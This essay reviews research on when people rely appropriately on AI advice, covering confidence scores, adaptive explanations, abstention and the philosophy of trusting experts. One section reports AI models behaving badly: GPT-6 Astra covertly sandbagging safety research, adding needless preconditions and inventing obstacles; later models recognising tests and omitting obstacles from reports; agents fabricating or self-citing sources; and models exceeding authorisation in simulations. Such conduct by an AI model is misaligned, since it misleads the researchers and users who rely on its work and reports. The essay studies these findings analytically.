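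People took up 57% of the advice when the scores were accurate, 70% when they were too high and 40% when they were too low. With accurate scores, the AI's help added about 12 percentage points to how often people were right, compared with about 7 when the scores were ten points too high or too low. People alone averaged 65% on these photographs, so those with accurate scores probably reached about 77% and did better than the AI alone.

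In a second experiment, another 126 people were told at the start whether their AI's scores were accurate, too high or too low. They then practised on ten photographs, learning after each one whether they had been right. About three-quarters of those with misleading scores now recognised the problem, but their results hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, the share of its advice that people took fell from 70% to 46%, while the gain in accuracy went from 7 points to 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

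People whose AI gave inflated confidence scores had stopped trusting its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. Since the scores ran ten points high, the useful response was to subtract ten and keep using the AI. The researchers' notice may have made this harder, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that was 90% confident but 70% accurate, a gap twice as large as the real one. Among people whose AI gave accurate confidence scores, the practice and feedback made no detectable difference.

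Feedback can teach people that something is wrong without teaching them what to do about it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, learning the right answers made people much less likely to follow an adviser that was always wrong, but that pattern is easy to spot. An AI that is right 70% of the time gives mixed evidence, and ten examples are too few to show where it tends to make mistakes.

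Even an accurate confidence score can't separate right answers from wrong ones among those with the same score. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions. If ten answers are each marked 70%, about three will be wrong, and people need their own knowledge or some way to check the answers to find which ones.

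### Descriptions of where a system fails

Users can be told about a system's weak spots instead of having to discover them through practice. In older work by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, people received short descriptions of the kinds of case on which an AI tended to fail. In three kinds of task, they became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it.

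A description of this kind helps people choose which answers to check, which a general warning can't do. Suppose the freelancer's chatbot gets 50 out of 1,000 tax questions wrong, and 30 of those errors fall among the 100 questions about rules that changed this year. Checking an answer costs her £5 and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. Checking every answer costs about £125 per error caught, compared with about £21 if she checks only the answers about new rules and about £281 if she checks only the others. Knowing where the errors are makes the chatbot much cheaper to use safely, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

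Describing an AI system's errors to users helps only if the errors cluster in ways people can recognise and the description is up to date. A description of last year's model may lead people to check the wrong things. Blanchard and colleagues call the approach promising but note that there is little evidence so far. None of the experiments they review compared how closely people check answers on risky subjects and on safe ones, so we don't yet know whether most people, without a description, already check a dosage more carefully than a film recommendation.

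### Matching the help to the user's trust

If some people rely too much on an AI and others too little, the same intervention will push some of them the wrong way. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore varied the intervention according to how much each person trusted the AI at the time. Doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients, and people with university degrees answered 30 science questions. Each person answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

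Before adding any help, the researchers compared trust with reliance in cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This doesn't prove that trust caused the errors, because a cautious doctor may both give low trust ratings and reject a lot of advice.

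The later experiments are better evidence because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when someone's trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In both cases, people made better decisions than those who got no extra help. Always giving everyone the supporting explanation was less useful, and it made the doctors less accurate.

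The largest clear effects come from a test with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, in which 60 people answered the science questions. Among people with low trust, the adaptive version raised acceptance of right answers from 35% to 56%. Among people with high trust, it cut acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 42%. Across both situations, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from about 17 percentage points to about 32.

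This version may have worked partly because the presence of an opposing argument was itself a relevant cue, showing that the model's answers had differed. The system generated ten answers to each question and used the most common one. For people with high trust, it took the opposing argument from one of the ten that had reached a different conclusion. If all ten agreed, it had no opposing argument to show.

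People with high trust also relied less on wrong answers when they had to wait ten seconds before accepting an answer, which gave them time to think. A message saying that the AI was thinking, shown for ten seconds before the answer, did not help people with low trust.

Outside the laboratory, a user's trust in a chatbot has to be estimated. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from the record of each session, but their methods were bad at identifying moments of very high or low trust. Users' stated trust was only weakly related to how often the AI had been right on the last five questions, even though they had learned the right answer each time.

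High trust is sometimes justified. If a system is right 98% of the time, a user who rates her trust in it at 9 out of 10 is about right, and constantly showing her objections to its answers would make her reliance worse. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs to respond to the difference between trust and trustworthiness. They also warn that a company could use the same estimates to manipulate its customers, for example by adding persuasion whenever their trust is low.

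### Systems that sometimes decline to answer

Some developers have tried to make models express doubt or withhold an answer when they are likely to be wrong. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's trust and made their own answers more accurate. A hedge leaves the answer in place and adds a cue, much like a confidence score in words. It is useful to the extent that the system hedges more often when it is wrong.

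Letting the AI decline to answer is a larger change. If the AI with the photographs gave no answer on the half where it is right 55% of the time, its remaining answers would be right 85% of the time instead of 70%. The underlying model would be the same, but the system people use would be more trustworthy on the questions it answered and no help on the rest. If users' results improved, the cause could be better answers, better judgement or both, and an experiment has to separate them.

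*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how withholding AI advice on some decisions affects whether people accept it on later ones, while holding the quality of the advice fixed. The study analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to take. Two of the options in each decision were equally good, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them. One group got advice on every decision. The other got none on two of the first six, chosen at random, and the researchers told people that the AI advised only when it judged that its input would help. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

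The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest switched in 53% of decisions if the AI sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it always advised. Everyone else switched in 68% and 73% of decisions respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found signs that occasionally getting no advice made the work feel less tiring for the self-rated experts, who otherwise had to keep weighing the AI's view against their own.

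These figures show that people accepted the AI's advice more often, but they can't show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI was never wrong. Switching from one good option to another also improves nothing, although the researchers found some evidence that the experts made more accurate choices. And since the AI withheld its advice at random, its silences were unrelated to the quality of the advice it gave. People who took them as a sign of careful selection trusted the AI more for a mistaken reason. A company with a bad model could get the same effect by having it withhold advice occasionally.

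### Which interventions improved decisions

The table gives the accuracy of people's final answers or judgements where the researchers measured it.

| Intervention | Task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Judging answers to hard exam problems | 54% | 60% |
| Full reasoning trace | Judging answers to hard exam problems | 54% | 60% |
| Explanations matched to trust | Science questions, where trust was very high or low and the user disagreed with the AI | 58% | 68% |
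| Relevant paragraphs instead of the full article | Checking facts taken from articles | 86% | 83% |
| AI-written explanation instead of the full article | Checking facts taken from articles | 86% | 81% |
| Honest confidence scores instead of inflated ones | Recognising cities | 7 points better than alone | 12 points better than alone |

Both differences in fact-checking accuracy could be due to chance. The note, the highlighting and the missing conclusion had no detectable effect on final accuracy for either the logic questions or the jars. On the logic questions, people in that experiment went from 36% right alone to 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, so there was plenty of room for the interventions to help.

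Users' judgement improved mostly on questions with one right answer, when they knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to answer the question themselves. When the answer was in a document, access to the text helped users tell right AI answers from wrong ones more than anything written about the text did. None of these experiments followed people for weeks, so they can't show whether users keep reading counter-arguments after the novelty wears off.

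In the comparisons where researchers controlled the AI's accuracy, it was wrong 29% to 50% of the time. Many current systems are wrong far less often on ordinary questions, which can reverse the ranking of the methods. If the wildlife answers had been wrong only 5% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the group with AI-written explanations would have been the most accurate. Its accuracy would have been about 95%, compared with 90% for the group with the full article and 84% for the group with the paragraphs. But it would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers.

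Out of 100 answers, people with the explanations would have accepted about three wrong ones and rejected about two right ones. People with the full article would have accepted about one wrong one and rejected nearly nine right ones. The full article is therefore better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If a misread invoice costs £10 and rechecking a correct one costs 50p, the error is 20 times as costly, so the full article is better. A wrong restaurant recommendation probably doesn't do enough harm to reach that threshold.

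## Can reliance be justified when the user cannot check the answer?

Access to the source text helped people more than anything written about it, but often no text would help. The man on warfarin can't assess the pharmacology, and if he asks a pharmacist, he can't check that answer either. People depended on experts in this way long before chatbots, and philosophers have asked what reason people have to believe experts.

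### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He also thinks he might never be able to follow the case for some of them, such as relativity, however long he studied, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

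Hardwig argues that beliefs a person cannot check can still be rational. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. She needs evidence that the expert has done the long and systematic inquiry the subject requires, but she doesn't need to know or understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to require people to hold the evidence for everything they believe. The members of a complex society together know far more than any one of them could learn alone, so under that requirement each discovery would make people less rational.

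Hardwig thinks deferring to experts is sometimes the only rational choice, because someone who insists on judging everything for herself ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He admits that a patient whose doctors disagree is in a painful position, but says she still shouldn't read up on the illness and make her own diagnosis.

Hardwig also says that the layperson's reason isn't evidence for the claim itself, since the case for the claim is no stronger once she learns that the expert has made it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that she does have evidence. The dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to act, because both sides think the layperson has a good reason. But Hardwig's point explains why it is a mistake to count the expert's word as an addition to the expert's evidence, as the trainee did with the press release.

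A chain of people relying on each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence. If a patient asks her family doctor to recommend a cardiologist, the cardiologist has to know about hearts. Hardwig's formula also assumes that the adviser has reasons, and Pritchard would deny that a chatbot has any. The formula still works if the chain ends with a tester instead, so that the user has good reason to believe that someone put many such questions to the system, knew the right answers and found that it usually gave them. The accountant met this condition, and the fault lay at the far end of his chain, where he couldn't see it. The student didn't, because he had no idea whether anyone had tested his chatbot.

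Sometimes a computer can check an answer that the user can't. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on it, as long as mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Few questions outside mathematics and programming allow such a check.

Hardwig adds that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. This supports following a chatbot instead of one's own guess, but not instead of a pharmacist who is a phone call away. The man with the sore knee is justified in relying on the chatbot only if it is good enough compared with the pharmacist, allowing for the trouble of phoning.

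### How a layperson can choose

Hardwig thinks a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, because detecting an incompetent doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worries that this makes trust blind. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

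Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of people who assess experts (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Of the ways laypeople judge human experts, track records carry over best to AI. A tester can put 10,000 questions to a chatbot in a day, far more than anyone could put to a cardiologist. Laypeople can also judge some records themselves. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. A chatbot's test record, however, covers only the version and the kinds of question that the testers used.

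Qualifications carry over less well from human experts to AI systems. A medical licence is evidence of more than the ability to pass the exam, because human abilities tend to go together and a doctor's abilities change little from one month to the next. A model may pass the same exam but fail at division, and its maker can replace it overnight with a different model.

Agreement among advisers is weak evidence unless they reached their views independently, and chatbots learn from much the same text. For example, five of six models gave Arizona voters the same outdated deadline. A chatbot's arguments are even weaker evidence, since it can argue fluently for any answer it is told to defend, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

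The interests that matter are mainly the company's. A company that sells a model gains from good scores, so its praise of the model is weaker evidence than its admission of a fault.

Using the list well takes some expertise. The freelancer would have to judge whether a published tax test resembles her question, which is hard without knowing the tax rules, and most people leave that judgment to others.

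### How judgements reach the user

Schlicker and colleagues call evidence from the system itself a primary cue and evidence from someone else's assessment a secondary cue. For example, a developer tests a model and publishes an accuracy figure. A certification body uses that figure, perhaps with tests of its own, to issue a label. A manager sees the label and buys the system, and an employee sees that the manager likes it. The employee's complaints may then reach the developer, who changes the model. Relying on other people's assessments saves a lot of work, and most people couldn't assess the technical documentation anyway.

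Secondary cues can be wrong because of fraud, as with the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or honest mistakes, as when a colleague recommends a tool she has barely used. Developers also leave things out, to be brief or to protect trade secrets, and a true figure can mislead when it appears alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a screening tool finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 10 healthy people. It is right about 960 patients, so its accuracy is 96%. A certifier who receives only that number can't tell that the tool misses 30 of the 50 sick patients.

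The size of a test matters too. If a model makes 2 errors in 100 answers, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. If it makes 200 errors in 10,000, the range is about 1.7% to 2.3%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the technical document OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time, gave "barely any details" about its internal test of how often the model makes things up. They said the document left out even the number of questions.

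An honest and complete assessment can still mislead someone whose needs are different. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, Bob relies on Alice's favourable view of a system because he assumes they want the same things from it. If they don't, he may wrongly conclude that it is trustworthy for him. Similarly, a certification body in the European Union could reject a system that an American one accepts, and a manager may call a system trustworthy because it cuts costs.

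Which AI model appears more likely to stay within its limits can depend on who tests it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed what the user has authorised when given a very hard or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra never did. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results can be right, since the scenarios differed, but someone who had read only one would have a confident and misleading idea of which model stays within its limits.

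Even with perfect certification or an accurate confidence score, a user who can't check a particular answer doesn't know whether it is wrong. A label of 95% accuracy therefore justifies her accepting the answers only if she could tolerate one in twenty being wrong.

### Evidence about the design, the company and outside oversight

Manzini and colleagues set conditions for trustworthiness on both the assistant and its developer, and they want users to have evidence at three levels. At the design level, developers should test the assistant throughout development and study how people use it, including whether its human-like features mislead them about what it can do. At the company level, they should publish commitments, set up review bodies and testing teams independent of the people building the product, and monitor the assistant after release. At the governance level, auditors, standards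 bodies and regulators should check the company's claims and give users a way to seek redress.

Good design alone doesn't justify reliance, because large models can behave in ways their makers didn't predict, and assistants will face situations that no one tested. For example, two users' assistants may compete for the same concert tickets. An assistant may also hold a lot of private information, so the user depends on how the company handles it.

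Good company practice isn't enough either. Companies have commercial reasons to present themselves well and sometimes legitimate reasons for secrecy, and AI has few settled standards for judging their internal procedures. Regulators may also find it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, because one company may build the underlying model and another the assistant.

Manzini and colleagues draw on philosophers who distinguish trust from confidence. A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's motives may still be confident in the doctor's care, because professional rules and the law govern what doctors do. Evidence at the three levels could give users the same kind of confidence in AI systems. Manzini and colleagues add that this evidence can only be a signal of trustworthiness, since some uncertainty about these systems will always remain.

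Evidence of trustworthiness is still weak at the company level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored the documents in which twelve leading developers explain how they will manage severe risks. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored only 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept them. These documents bear on how far a user can hold a developer to its word, though not on whether its chatbot answers tax questions correctly.

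Competing AI companies can do some of the checking that users cannot. In 2025 OpenAI reported the results of safety tests that Anthropic had run on OpenAI's models, and said they confirmed its own finding that its reasoning models did best. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them, although both companies may want the industry to look careful.

### A capable system that holds back

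In Hardwig's account, a layperson who relies on an expert assumes that the expert will give the answer if they know it. This assumption may not hold for AI systems. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research than it was capable of, without telling the researchers who were using it.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, describes how the problem came to light in August. Staff complained that Astra kept adding unnecessary preconditions, dropping solutions that worked and reporting technical obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher, who was studying sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

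To test this, OpenAI took coding tasks and made two versions of each. The code did the same thing in both, but the names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially the same on both versions. OpenAI then removed attempts step by step to see what explained Astra's gap.

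| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those where the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the shortfall therefore came from attempts in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down any decision to do less. The shortfall tended to occur alongside ethical doubts, which makes sense because some safety research looks harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities, though it couldn't exclude motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points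 during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI couldn't establish why.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi finds the result extremely alarming and collects other researchers' reactions, some much calmer. One of these researchers, Neel Nanda, says that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. This difference matters for reliance because a researcher who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, while one who gets a poor attempt may conclude that her idea doesn't work.

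The effect seems to be rare in ordinary work, at least where it appears in the model's reasoning. In 0.25% of requests about safety and 0.11% of requests about capabilities from OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. These figures are probably underestimates, since the coding tests showed that the model could do less without writing down such a decision.

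The experiment shows that accuracy on one kind of task can fail to carry over to another that looks the same to the tester. Someone who had measured Astra on the capabilities version and expected the same on the safety version would have expected 60% more finished work than she got. Checking whether the test tasks resembled her own wouldn't have warned her, because the code did the same thing in both versions. The wording and apparent purpose made the difference. OpenAI didn't test other subjects, but the patient who got a generic referral where a psychiatrist got detailed advice was in a similar position. An innocent tax question that sounds like evasion might also get less thorough help than the freelancer would expect from her past use of the chatbot.

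Reliance is harder to justify when nobody can check the answers, because testers build a system's record from questions whose answers someone can check. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* argues that people could learn much more about what AI systems can do if models didn't deliberately hold back on work that people can check, but it leaves open whether they do. Even if models don't hold back on that work, a good record on it wouldn't show how hard they try on work people can't check. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* (2026) names judging research ideas and writing complex software as work whose quality may become nearly impossible to verify.

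A model may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Greater ability can come with less candour. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which came between the two, after finding it better at complex tasks but less reliable in describing what it had done.

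Even a cited source may be no evidence that an answer is correct. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) describes an unreleased agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. Another model couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California, so it invented some and attributed them to a legitimate source. Either answer would have looked well supported to a user.

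OpenAI published these findings against its commercial interest, which makes them more believable by Goldman's criteria. They also suggest that users who can't judge an answer can still put the same request to a different model, or reword it so that its purpose looks different, and see whether the quality changes. This would have exposed the gap in Astra, though it can't reveal a fault that both models share.

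### Decisions with no known right answer

The cases so far have all had a right answer, even if the user couldn't tell what it was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have taken the idea of matching trust to trustworthiness from such cases and applied it to many that have no right answer.

In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool gave a correct answer and the hiker followed it, which experimenters would count as appropriate reliance. But whether to trust the tool was only a small part of the decision. The hiker also had to decide whether to choose a path at once, wait for the fog to clear, turn back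 or ask someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration assumes three things. There must be a known right answer, because otherwise nobody can say how trustworthy the system is. The standard for judging the system must stay the same. The person's goals and options must also be fixed in advance, so that the only choice left is whether to accept the advice. They call decisions that meet these conditions small-world problems. In a large-world problem, people can't list everything that might happen or find out how likely it is. Benk and Sokol cite L. J. Savage, who helped found the theory of maximising expected utility and thought it ridiculous to apply that theory to large-world problems.

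The hiker's injury can be partly explained as misuse, since the tool was trustworthy for finding the shorter path but not for getting down safely. This doesn't answer the objection, because calling it misuse assumes that the hiker had already worked out that shelter mattered more than distance.

A more ambitious reply is that a better formal definition of the decision would be enough. The framework of Guo and colleagues, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker, could include waiting and turning back as options and put a value on getting home dry. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework needs known values, ideal updating of beliefs and a best possible score to compare people with. Someone who has all of these has already worked out what the decision was about, which was the hard part. They also resist a suggestion by Hullman and colleagues that studies without such a framework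 can only describe what people do, not judge whether they did well, since that would exclude the decisions where help matters most.

Their answer seems right about what a formal definition can't do, but a rough calculation can often settle a question even when much is unknown. The freelancer doesn't need to know whether her chatbot is right 80% or 95% of the time, because a £5 check is worth making at any accuracy below about 99.7%. The calculation fails when it leaves out something important, as the hiker's tool left out shelter.

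Appropriate reliance has no meaning when a question has no right answer. Justified reliance applies better to such questions, because it depends on the person's evidence. But evidence that a system answers factual questions well gives little reason to expect that it will help someone decide whether to leave a job or accept a risky treatment in old age. Benk and Sokol would evaluate the process behind such decisions, asking whether the person considered the goals that mattered to her and chose a sensible way to decide. An AI could help by raising options she had missed.

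They acknowledge that this is hard to put into practice, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after the injury. They offer no experiment showing that help with the process leads to better decisions. They still want to keep trust calibration, which they think suits well-defined problems such as reading invoices.

### When the system changes its user

Benk and Sokol's worry about a stable standard is the hardest to answer. Trustworthiness depends on what a person needs, so a system that changes those needs can change its own trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues note that users' standards are often vague at first and become more definite with use. They also note that users may get better at noticing a system's faults, or get worse at it through habit.

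Whether a user should rely on an answer she cannot check can depend on how much a wrong answer would cost. Suppose a freelancer's chatbot answers 75% of her tax questions correctly, and she has no practical way to check its answers. If she spends an evening worth £60 on each question, she gets 90% right herself. When a wrong answer would cost £300, she should accept the chatbot's answer, which costs her £75 on average, compared with £90 for doing the work. When a wrong answer would cost £2,000, she should do the work herself, at an average cost of £260 instead of £500.

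Now suppose that she leaves two years of small questions to the chatbot and loses practice, so that she would get only 70% right. Answering the next £2,000 question herself would cost her £660 on average, so she should accept the chatbot's answer and an average loss of £500. The rule now favours the chatbot for large questions because her skill has declined, even though the chatbot has not improved. Each decision was correct by the rule, yet she is an average of £240 worse off on each large question than she was at the start. The figures are invented, but the endoscopists who got worse at diagnosis without AI suggest that the loss of skill is real in some kinds of work.

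Harm to a user's goals is harder to detect than a financial loss. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him find a job that leaves more time for his children. After months of conversation about salaries, he wants the best-paid job he can get, and the assistant finds it for him. The assistant has met his current goal but not his original one. He may have learned something true about himself, since people often discover what they want while deciding, and a good friend might have changed his mind in the same way. But the assistant may also have pushed him toward higher pay because its maker earns a commission from employers. His satisfaction with the job doesn't show which happened.

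Anthropic requires that a person would endorse their reliance if they reflected on it, but this helps only if the reflection is independent of the system. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, one conversation changed many people's minds, so someone who reflects with the same assistant's help may simply endorse what it has led them to want. Experiments on trust mostly avoid this problem by giving every participant the same fixed goal.

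A person can keep some of their old standard for comparison. The man could write down what he wants from a job before he first asks the AI, and show the note to someone who knew him then. The freelancer could do a few small questions by hand each year and have an adviser mark them. Each £300 question would cost her about £15 more than accepting the chatbot's answer, plus the adviser's fee, and she would learn whether she still gets nine out of ten right.
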